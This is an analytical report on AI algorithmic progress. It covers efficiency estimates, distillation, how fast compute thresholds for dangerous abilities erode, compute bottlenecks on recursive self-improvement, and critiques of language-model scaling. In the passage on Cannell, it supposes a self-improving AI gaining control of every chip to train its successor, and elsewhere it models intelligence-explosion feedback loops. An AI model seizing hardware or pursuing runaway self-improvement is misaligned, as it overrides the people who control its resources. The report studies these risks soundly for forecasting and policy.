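Another problem is that later models have had more chances to see benchmark questions in training, and their developers have had more time to prepare them for those tests. That would make progress look faster than it is. Ho makes only a small deduction for this, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks, but he admits that he can't quantify it. The problem affects the 2024 study less, because it measured errors in predicting text, which test preparation hardly changes. But that measure would also miss most of the gain from reasoning training.

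*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute. Some critics object to counting this gain as algorithmic progress, because part of the compute has only moved from training to use. The natural reply is that any new method is algorithmic progress. The objection matters little for a single attack, which can take little compute even if the model reasons for a long time, and much more for AI that does research all day.

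### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the 2024 estimate implies language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the changes responsible, they started with a small transformer, swapped out one modern component at a time, such as the way the network marks word order or the rule for adjusting its parameters, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains together overstated their combined effect. It predicted that the modern network would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total efficiency gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

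They think the missing gains appear only in large training runs. When they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the transformer's lead grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continues up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching to the transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between parameters and text, as Chinchilla did, cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted cuts it by 2.6. Together, these changes reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3,400, or 2.1 per year. Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the gain.

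*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes how this can mislead. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one at the scale of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A developer adopts it in 2018 and then only buys more chips. Measured against the old design, the developer's methods seem to improve tenfold in seven years, or about 39% a year, although they have not changed since 2018.

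Whether progress appears at all can therefore depend on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that send each token through only part of the network, as DeepSeek-V3 does. The advantage of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two against an ordinary transformer.

The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, though, from networks with at most 29 million parameters. In the Epoch AI overview, Ho points out that the runs used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well, and nobody has put the same effort into large LSTMs, which may explain part of the gap.

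A one-off change from 2017 also can't explain much of the recent progress. Ho notes that AI improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress comes mostly from making transformers larger. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for signs that extra compute helped later models more than it helped those from late 2022 and 2023. All the estimated changes were increases, but none was statistically significant. So the transformer may well have increased the returns to scale when it arrived, but there is no good evidence that later methods have increased them further.

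### Better methods or better data?

Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and its correct settings, improvements to the core of learning have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for sending tokens through only part of the network, less than 1.5 for five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2 for everything they left out. He says he isn't an expert on training language models, and he raised his total from 3–5 after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen newer techniques, including an optimiser called Muon, which the reader credited with a factor of two by itself. A member of the Gundlach team replied that these techniques came after the period their paper covers.

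Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the compute needed for a given ability was then falling about 4-fold a year. Over seven years that would be a factor of about 16,000, and even allowing for a slower start, Byrnes can't see where such a gain could have come from. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and because the chips spend longer waiting for each other, the share of their peak speed that it can use falls from 60% to 40%. Engineers then get it back to 60%. To the company, that looks like a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But it is only using its chips as well as it did before, so anyone who multiplies the growth in chips by 1.5 counts the recovery twice. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei meant, and unlike Amodei he hasn't seen Anthropic's results. His example is still a good reason not to combine a developer's own figure with a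 separate count of chips.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for more of the progress than better methods. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with the later Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their design and training set-up are practically identical, he says, but Qwen3 is far better because its developers replaced mostly random web pages with text much closer to the tasks models are tested on. He admits that he is relying on his experience in the field, and suggests settling the matter by training an old design and a new one, each on old data and on new data, with the same compute.

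Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of that experiment. They picked a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the two gains would give 44, but the savings overlap, as they did for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

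This is the best direct evidence that data matters more, but training GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. They expect careful selection of text to help a large model less, since it has room for good and bad text alike. They also think better recipes kept very large training runs from breaking down, which their experiment couldn't measure. Most of the newer collections they tested are better selections from the same web pages. Developers can't keep selecting from a fixed stock forever, though they can pay experts to write more text or have AI generate it.

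The source of the gains affects who benefits. A small group can download a public text collection as easily as a large company can, but it can't download the exercises that the leading developers buy. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply such material, at around $1 billion each. Gains from these exercises are also uneven across skills. If developers pay for thousands of coding exercises, the compute needed for good coding falls quickly, while the compute needed for a skill without exercises may hardly fall.

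### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019. According to Andrej Karpathy, whose posts Byrnes quotes, that took 32 of Google's chips running for a week at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. Karpathy's own model, nanochat, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight H100s, which cost him $73. The price of matching GPT-2 on these tasks has fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving roughly every nine months.

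Byrnes suggests how the 600 might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Making fuller use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| All together | 600 |

He chose these factors to see whether his general account could explain the total, and says he didn't check them in detail. The hardware factor has the most support, since Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys about 30% more FLOP each year, which compounds to about sixfold over seven years. The data factor is plausible because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while Karpathy used a collection filtered for educational value, and such text is good preparation for a test of knowledge and reasoning.

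Only two of the four factors are algorithmic progress, meaning that they reduce the FLOP needed. Cheaper chips and fuller use of them reduce the cost but not the number of operations. Together, the two algorithmic factors give a reduction of 5 × 8 = 40 times in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year, the same rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. Counting the whole 600-fold fall in cost as algorithmic progress would overstate the rate as 2.5 times a year.

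Gains from using hardware more fully are also limited, because no one can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. A reader of Byrnes's post collected figures from 2019 to 2025 showing that large training runs used between 30% and 55%, with no steady rise.

### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation can make an ability seem to need less compute than it did. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's ability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, so the two training runs together took 103% of BERT's compute. Comparing DistilBERT's run with BERT's suggests a 33-fold saving only because it leaves out DistilBERT's reliance on BERT.

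Distillation does more to spread dangerous abilities than to create them. Ho points out that a developer who has trained models only up to 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce those models' abilities with less compute, but not to go beyond them.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that the compute needed to run a model of given quality has fallen about threefold a year. A reader objected that distillation should help only once, when developers first start using it, and that small models should then improve no faster than large ones. Byrnes replied that each new large model reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, even if nobody improves distillation itself. For example, suppose one developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils the later Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two small models could perform equally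 well, because the smaller one was distilled from a better model. If he is right, this kind of saving would slow down soon after the largest models stopped improving.

### From 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, which is about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 290 H100s for 100 days, in ln 100 / ln r years. The table also shows how long it would take to reach 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one RTX 4090 gaming card could supply in 100 days.

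| Fall per year | Years to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years to one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han) | 10.2 | 27 |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 4.2 | 11 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 16 times (MIRI's median) | 1.7 | 4.3 |

Errors in estimating this rate can put forecasts off by years. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI would match people may have been more than a decade too late because she set the rate too low. If the rate is high, laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute will fail to cover increasingly capable models.

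The row that applies depends on the developer. MIRI's figure is the natural one for a developer who is catching up and can copy published methods, use good data and learn from a stronger model's outputs. Developers of the open-weight models that trail the frontier by a few months on cybersecurity tests fit this description. A group without access to a stronger model or expensive data would probably do worse than the middle rows suggest.

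If Gundlach and colleagues are right, methods that save a great deal of compute in large training runs save much less in small ones. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new methods may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of about 20, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to better hardware over ten years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is far above that and larger than any run they considered, so it should get most of the benefit. The run on a gaming card is more doubtful, because it would use less than a five-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute, and nobody has shown that the best methods of 2026 could give a model dangerous abilities with so little compute.

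The last column also assumes that the fall continues for years, and at some point it has to stop. If the compute needed fell 16-fold every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take a single FLOP in 22 years, which is absurd. We can't tell from past gains what the minimum is. Carlsmith's central estimate puts 20 years of human learning at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If he is right, the minimum for what a person can learn is probably no higher than that, unless evolution supplied much of the ability in advance. The minimum could be far lower for a narrow skill such as finding flaws in software. A threefold fall each year would bring today's 10²⁶ FLOP down to Carlsmith's estimate in less than five years, but we can't tell from the trend alone whether methods descended from the transformer could get that far.

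## Does finding a better method itself take more compute?

The compute needed for a given ability fell while researchers were getting more and more hardware to experiment on, so the trend can't show how much they would have discovered without the extra hardware. If the search for better methods needs little hardware, a small team almost anywhere could make a dangerous discovery, but if it needs data centres, the discovery will probably come from a company that already owns them.

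### A small team with a new kind of learner

Byrnes, who thinks one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI, argued in 2025 that a small group will probably find a better method with very little warning. He doesn't expect language models to ever reach superintelligence. He thinks they lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that people have, and that developers make up for it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

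Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same layers. He thinks it starts out as a general learning method with random settings. The design is small enough to fit in the genome, yet people with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets.

Byrnes expects a brain-like learner would need less than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. He imagines researchers with perhaps ten H100s and training runs lasting a couple of weeks. At 40% of peak speed, one such run would use about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a four-thousandth of what GPT-4 took.

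Byrnes also thinks most of the work will come before the new method produces impressive results. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written, but a brain-like learner would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with Go. Getting a program like that to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that level took very little more. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research, over no more than about two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, which puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes's estimate doesn't depend on AI improving itself, because he expects the new method to be powerful before it is good at AI research.

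Even a very valuable method could still be undiscovered. Byrnes admits that very profitable inventions rarely arrive years after they became possible, but it does happen. People took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, for example. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics with a million-dollar prize, which may have a short proof that nobody has thought of. These examples show that a simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time, but not that a better AI method exists.

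One of Byrnes's readers argued that people expect AGI soon only because language models have done so well. If language models can't lead to AGI, this reader saw little reason to expect a replacement within ten years, since neuroscientists have looked for the brain's method for decades. Another reader replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford the right experiments. About 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what a brain computes in a lifetime, cost $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. The second reader thought this was a real reason to expect a discovery, but not enough by itself to raise the chance of one within ten years above about 25%. This argument makes the discovery depend on cheap hardware, which Byrnes's account mostly doesn't.

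A third reader pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and xLSTM, match it without clearly beating it. That suggests most of the gains come from scale. Someone replied that these networks all use the same general approach and might share its limits, which seems fair.

Byrnes's account also has a problem. If a brain-like learner looks like a toy until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, its inventors will have as much trouble recognising its potential as anyone else. Small experiments would do little to help them decide which of many unimpressive systems to pursue.

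### Waiting for the next breakthrough

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks that even people who expect language models to fail shouldn't assume AGI is far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he estimates the wait for the next big breakthrough with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years. He expects one as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, to take 16 more years.

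Alexander doesn't give a formula, but his numbers fit a standard one. If a years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least another t years is

a / (a + t).

The chance falls to three-quarters when t is a third of a, and to a half when t equals a. Alexander doesn't give the last column in the table, which follows from the same formula.

| Size of breakthrough | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
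|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

He stresses the 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance comes within three to five years, which is much too high to ignore. But by the same rule, there is a 25% chance that it takes more than 27 years.

Applied to the past, the rule would have been badly wrong in both directions, though not by more than it allows for. Alexander lists six landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024. Someone who applied the rule in 1976, nine years after the second landmark, would have expected the next one around 1985, but it came in 2010. Under the rule, the chance of waiting at least that long was about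 one in five. In 2016 the rule would have predicted another six years until the next landmark, but the transformer arrived after one. The chance of it arriving that soon was one in seven.

Five gaps between landmarks are too few to test it properly. The gaps get shorter, from 43 years to two, and Alexander thinks progress will be faster than he estimated because there are now far more AI researchers and AI will help them. But the list also becomes more detailed towards the present. Few people would consider step-by-step reasoning as important as deep learning. Without the last two entries, only three gaps remain.

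A more serious problem is that he estimates when a breakthrough as big as the transformer will arrive, and such a breakthrough might not lead to AGI. The sceptics he is answering think the transformer itself was a huge breakthrough that doesn't lead there. If only half of such breakthroughs would be enough, the 25% chance falls to about 12%.

Alexander's point about hardware is stronger. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and he says developers spent most of that time scaling up. They wouldn't have to do that again, because the data centres already exist. If language models stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried ideas researchers had already proposed.

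The Memphis cluster of 200,000 H100s can supply about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. Researchers could use it to test 100 proposed methods in about two weeks, giving each one 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the compute used to train GPT-3. No one had enough computing power to do that when the transformer was new.

Researchers spent those five years experimenting as well as building, and learned how to train chatbots on human feedback and how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. A successor would need its own experiments of this kind.

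The chips might not suit the new method either. One of Byrnes's readers asked whether graphics chips would still be useful for a design very different from today's. Transformers run well on graphics chips because a transformer processes thousands of tokens at the same time. A learner that had to finish each step before starting the next would leave most of a large cluster idle.

### Did cheap hardware produce the ideas?

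In a comment on the 2023 LessWrong post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, Gwern calls measurements of algorithmic progress like the one based on AlexNet "time-travel" comparisons, and he thinks most people misread them. They count the compute that the finished method uses but leave out everything its inventors used to find it.

Gwern argues that most of the better methods would never have appeared if the price of a FLOP had never fallen. Researchers short of compute would have spent their time on hand-made tweaks of no lasting value. They couldn't have run the trial and error that published papers leave out. Anyone who did find the right idea could have tested it only at a small scale, where the results would have convinced nobody.

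Some people conclude from the measurements that better methods account for about half of all progress, but Gwern finds the implications absurd. He asks readers to imagine that chips had stopped improving in 2011, when a top gaming card had 3 gigabytes of memory. On this view, AI would have kept improving at half speed on those cards. A program would have started beating every Go professional around 2023, and GPT-4 would have followed a decade later.

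Nobody can run that experiment, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with scale, so on 2011 hardware it might have seemed too small to be worth the trouble. Another reader of the post recalled that DeepMind tried something like 17 configurations before AlphaGo worked, and might have given up sooner if each had cost twice as much.

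Another commenter pointed out that this kind of research needs many fairly small runs rather than one huge one. If so, the search could take a lot of compute in total without needing a giant cluster, and a group could spread it over many sites.

Developers seem to use more compute searching for better methods than training final models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a public product. The paper cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. At that ratio, a developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a final model uses another 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on experiments and other training. But companies with plenty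 of chips will find ways to use them, so their compute use doesn't show the minimum that the discoveries required.

### How much is left to find?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell doubts that anyone will find a method that needs far less compute, however much hardware they have. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving from human level to far beyond it in days or hours.) Evolution tried out brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers have since arrived at the same solution, he says, a neural network that builds an approximate model of the world from experience. A design that suddenly cut compute by several orders of magnitude would have to be very different from this one and very hard to find. It would also have to run well on chips that manufacturers increasingly tailor to the present design.

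Cannell uses video games as an example. Each new generation of hardware let programmers do things that had been impossible before, and they soon got nearly as much out of it as anyone could. Even a very clever engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine to run on an Atari 2600. Cannell concludes that software lags only a little behind hardware.

AI software has lagged further than that. The FLOP needed to match GPT-2 fell perhaps 40-fold in the seven years after OpenAI trained it, so the first programs to run on a new generation of chips can be far from the best. This doesn't refute Cannell, who denies only that a huge saving will come suddenly.

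The argument from evolution also has a gap. Distantly related animals may have reached similar designs because they all had to build brains out of slow cells and feed them, and engineers don't have those constraints.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell says that training a brain-sized network for one human lifetime takes roughly as much compute as training a network a hundredth of the size for far longer. The results would differ, and he thinks GPT-4 lacked much of a human expert's fluid intelligence. His argument leaves room for a method that needs far less data but no less compute. Readers of the essay replied that AI could surpass people without better software, because nothing stops a company from building an artificial brain the size of a factory.

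Even an AI that could redesign itself would need hardware to train the next version. Cannell assumed that a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, that each level above it takes ten times as much, and that the world's million best chips could supply 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If human-level AI takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the first step beyond it would occupy all of those chips for ten days. This part of his case is now weaker, because all the AI chips of late 2026 could supply about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day, enough for the same step in about 17 hours. To train that fast, an AI would still have to gain control of every chip and make them work together.

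### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists have a standard way to describe how far one input can replace another. Applied to AI research, it treats output as a combination of compute for experiments, K, and the work of researchers, L:

output = (w × K^p + (1 − w) × L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight w sets how much compute matters compared with researchers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can increase its output without limit by adding researchers. If σ is below 1, the number of chips limits its output no matter how many researchers it adds.

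Take an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights. Then p is −1 and the formula becomes

output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

When compute (K) and researchers (L) are both 1, output is 1. Ten times as many researchers raise it to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82. With unlimited researchers, the second term disappears and output is 1 / 0.5, or 2. A million geniuses with the same chips could therefore at most double the research. If the compute needed for a given ability had been falling threefold a year, it would at first fall at most ninefold a year.

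The next table shows what happens at other elasticities, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Researchers | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.89 | Output if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.33 | 1.4 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 7.3 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2 | about 325 | unlimited |

The ceiling for an elasticity of 0.89 is so high that it would hardly matter for years. Knowing only that σ is below 1 therefore doesn't help much in predicting how soon a shortage of chips would slow research. The table also overstates what large numbers of researchers would achieve, because they often duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli includes this duplication in his model of AI-driven research, but he leaves out experimental compute and says the model can't show when a shortage of it would prevent runaway progress.

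The two larger elasticities in the table come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

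They then tried a second version, because experiments may have to grow along with the best models to remain informative about them. This time they counted how many runs the size of a leading model a company could afford for research, rather than raw FLOP. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but leading models use 100 times as much of it, each full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. By this measure, the cost of experiments had risen faster than the cost of researchers, and companies kept paying for experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate can't be distinguished from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

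The data don't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no research compute figures for most of the companies, so they applied one ratio to every company in every year, taken from a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. This assumes that the number of full-sized experiments each company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training in 2024, though the sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change either elasticity, but a ratio that drifted over the years would.

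The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but in their model an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research. The margin of error is wide enough that the true value could be above or below 1.

The second version seems closer to how AI research works, since some improvements show their full value only in large runs. It allows for researchers who can learn from small experiments. Someone who can predict a full-sized result from runs a thousandth of the size can do 1,000 experiments with the compute of one full-sized run. But a fixed advantage of that kind only raises the ceiling. To keep moving past it, researchers would have to get steadily better at learning from small runs, and perhaps AI researchers would.

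### When the researchers are AIs

When AI systems do the research, better methods let more of them run on the same chips, and those extra researchers can look for still better methods. Whitfill and Wu find that if researchers can easily substitute for compute, progress can keep accelerating as long as the supply of AI researchers grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. If they can't, progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that human researchers alone would already have started the acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

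Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI's contribution to AI research could keep progress accelerating if companies added no more staff or chips. They conclude that this feedback is "not currently strong enough". They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They roughly estimate that each one-point rise in the index has made AI research about 9% more productive, but progress would need a gain of at least 15% per point to keep accelerating.

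Based on scaling studies, Cunningham and colleagues assume that making methods ten times as efficient adds about 15 points, so a 9% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6. Their 15% threshold roughly implies that 9% more research eventually makes methods 9% more efficient. If so, when each point adds 9% more research, the first point leads to another 0.6, then about 0.3, and the gains die out at a total of about 2.4 points. When each point adds 15% more research, it leads to one more point, and progress continues by itself.

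The 9% comes from what engineers say about their own productivity. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a self-assessed gain of about fourfold, while a METR survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. A fourfold gain over a 16-point rise in the index would be 9% a point, and a twofold gain over the same rise would be 4%. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees later reported would be 17%, which is over the threshold, but it came with a better model and so should be spread over more points. The conclusion therefore depends on which group best judges how much AI helps them.

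Other figures from the companies are more concrete but hard to interpret. Anthropic's Favaro and Clark report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but AI makes it easy to write more code, which isn't necessarily more research. OpenAI reports that agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but its figures don't measure how much those tasks contributed to better models. Cunningham and colleagues report that in published tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but mostly fail at complex debugging.

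That unevenness could make progress come in spurts. For example, AI might quickly perfect the software that controls the chips, but the gain from that is limited, and other parts of the work would then slow progress. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of that size.

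Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI researchers by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. That number reflects how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. For the loop's strength to reach 15%, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. No company has published what share it spends this way. The 0.15 to 0.3 range comes from a study of older models, so better data could change the required share a lot.

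They think the feedback has been getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon sustain itself. Even if it does, AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at work that is harder to check. Their test also holds the number of chips fixed, but AI companies use their revenue to buy more, so research can keep speeding up even while the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

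## Could present methods fall short at any amount of compute?

Faster research helps only if the methods have room to improve, and several well-known AI researchers doubt that they have much. Some think a language model could never become AGI, however much compute it had. Others think more compute would keep making models better but would become too expensive for anyone to afford. If language models lack something essential, they should keep failing some kind of task however large they get. If expense is the limit, costs should rise faster than ability.

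### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. An AI with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of possible actions before taking them. In April 2026 LeCun said that almost no AI agents could predict the results of their actions, and that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He made much the same argument in Seoul in October (Nam, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026).

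LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative called JEPA. JEPA learns by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, rather than the next word. For example, it might predict that a glass pushed off a table will break, but not where each splinter will land.

Yann LeCun argues that text alone can't teach a system enough about the world. In IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he calculates that the 20 to 30 trillion tokens used to train a language model take up about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has taken in more than 100 terabytes through sight alone, based on some 16,000 waking hours and an optic nerve that carries about 2 megabytes a second. Gwern's reply, that most of this data is repetitive and that people born blind often have normal intelligence, applies here too.

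Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thinks neural networks also need symbols, the explicit rules that ordinary programs follow. A network produces plausible output, which isn't always true. Marcus wrote in The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I.* that more data improves language models only up to a point. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports his claim that AI companies have quietly adopted his approach since late 2023 by surrounding their models with conventional software.

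In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of source code for its programming assistant, Claude Code. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs an instruction and the program carries it out. That percentage doesn't show how much the software contributes compared with the model, because the model's parameters aren't part of the code. But if companies already build the hybrid that Marcus recommends, his argument gives little reason to expect them to stall.

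Sutton doesn't think language models are the right thing to scale, though many people read his essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a defence of scaling. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. He also said that they have no goal in the outside world and don't learn from their own successes and mistakes once training ends. He wants an agent that keeps learning from experience for as long as it runs, and he expects such agents to overtake systems that rely on human writing, much as learning programs overtook hand-written rules in Go.

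Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that research ideas had replaced scale as the main limit on progress. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. He thought the main problem was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. Sutskever guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

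Amodei takes the opposite view. Infobae reports that in February 2026 he restated his 2017 idea that clever new methods matter much less than compute, data and the length of training.

### When the text runs out

Even if language models lack nothing essential, developers still need enough text to train bigger ones. Epoch AI has estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text and that developers could exhaust them between 2026 and 2032, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. That stock is about ten times what LeCun assumes and 20 times what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.

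The amount of compute that a developer can use before the text runs out depends on the size of the model. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens for each active parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 750 billion active parameters, and training it would take

6 × 750 billion × 300 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is only about three times what Grok 4 took. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, only a fifth of what all the AI chips of late 2026 could supply in 100 days. To use the rest, a developer would need either an even larger model relative to the amount of text, or other training material, such as video or AI-written text.

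Running out of text might not matter much for prediction error, though. By the Chinchilla formula, limited text would add between 0.003 and 0.036 to the error at 300 trillion tokens, depending on which of the three sets of constants is used. That is 3% to 15% of a Chinchilla-sized model's reducible error. If the formula holds so far beyond the data it was fitted to, a large enough model trained on all this text would predict text almost as well as any model could. More text of the same kind would then do little to give the model any abilities it still lacked.

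This supports LeCun and Sutton more than the shortage itself does. It isn't conclusive, because important abilities might depend on removing the last small amount of error, as Gwern's figure for errors of logic suggests.

### One bit from a million tokens

Reinforcement learning doesn't need more text, only tasks that a program can mark, but the model learns very little from each attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information the two stages of training can give a model for the same amount of computation.

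In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates that a typical token provides a partly trained model with only about 3 bits of new information, because the model can already predict much of what comes next.

Now suppose a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters writes a million tokens while working on a long programming task. A program then marks the result as a pass or a fail. Writing the tokens and learning from them takes roughly

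6 × 37 billion × 1 million ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

If the model passes with probability p, the mark gives on average

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits.

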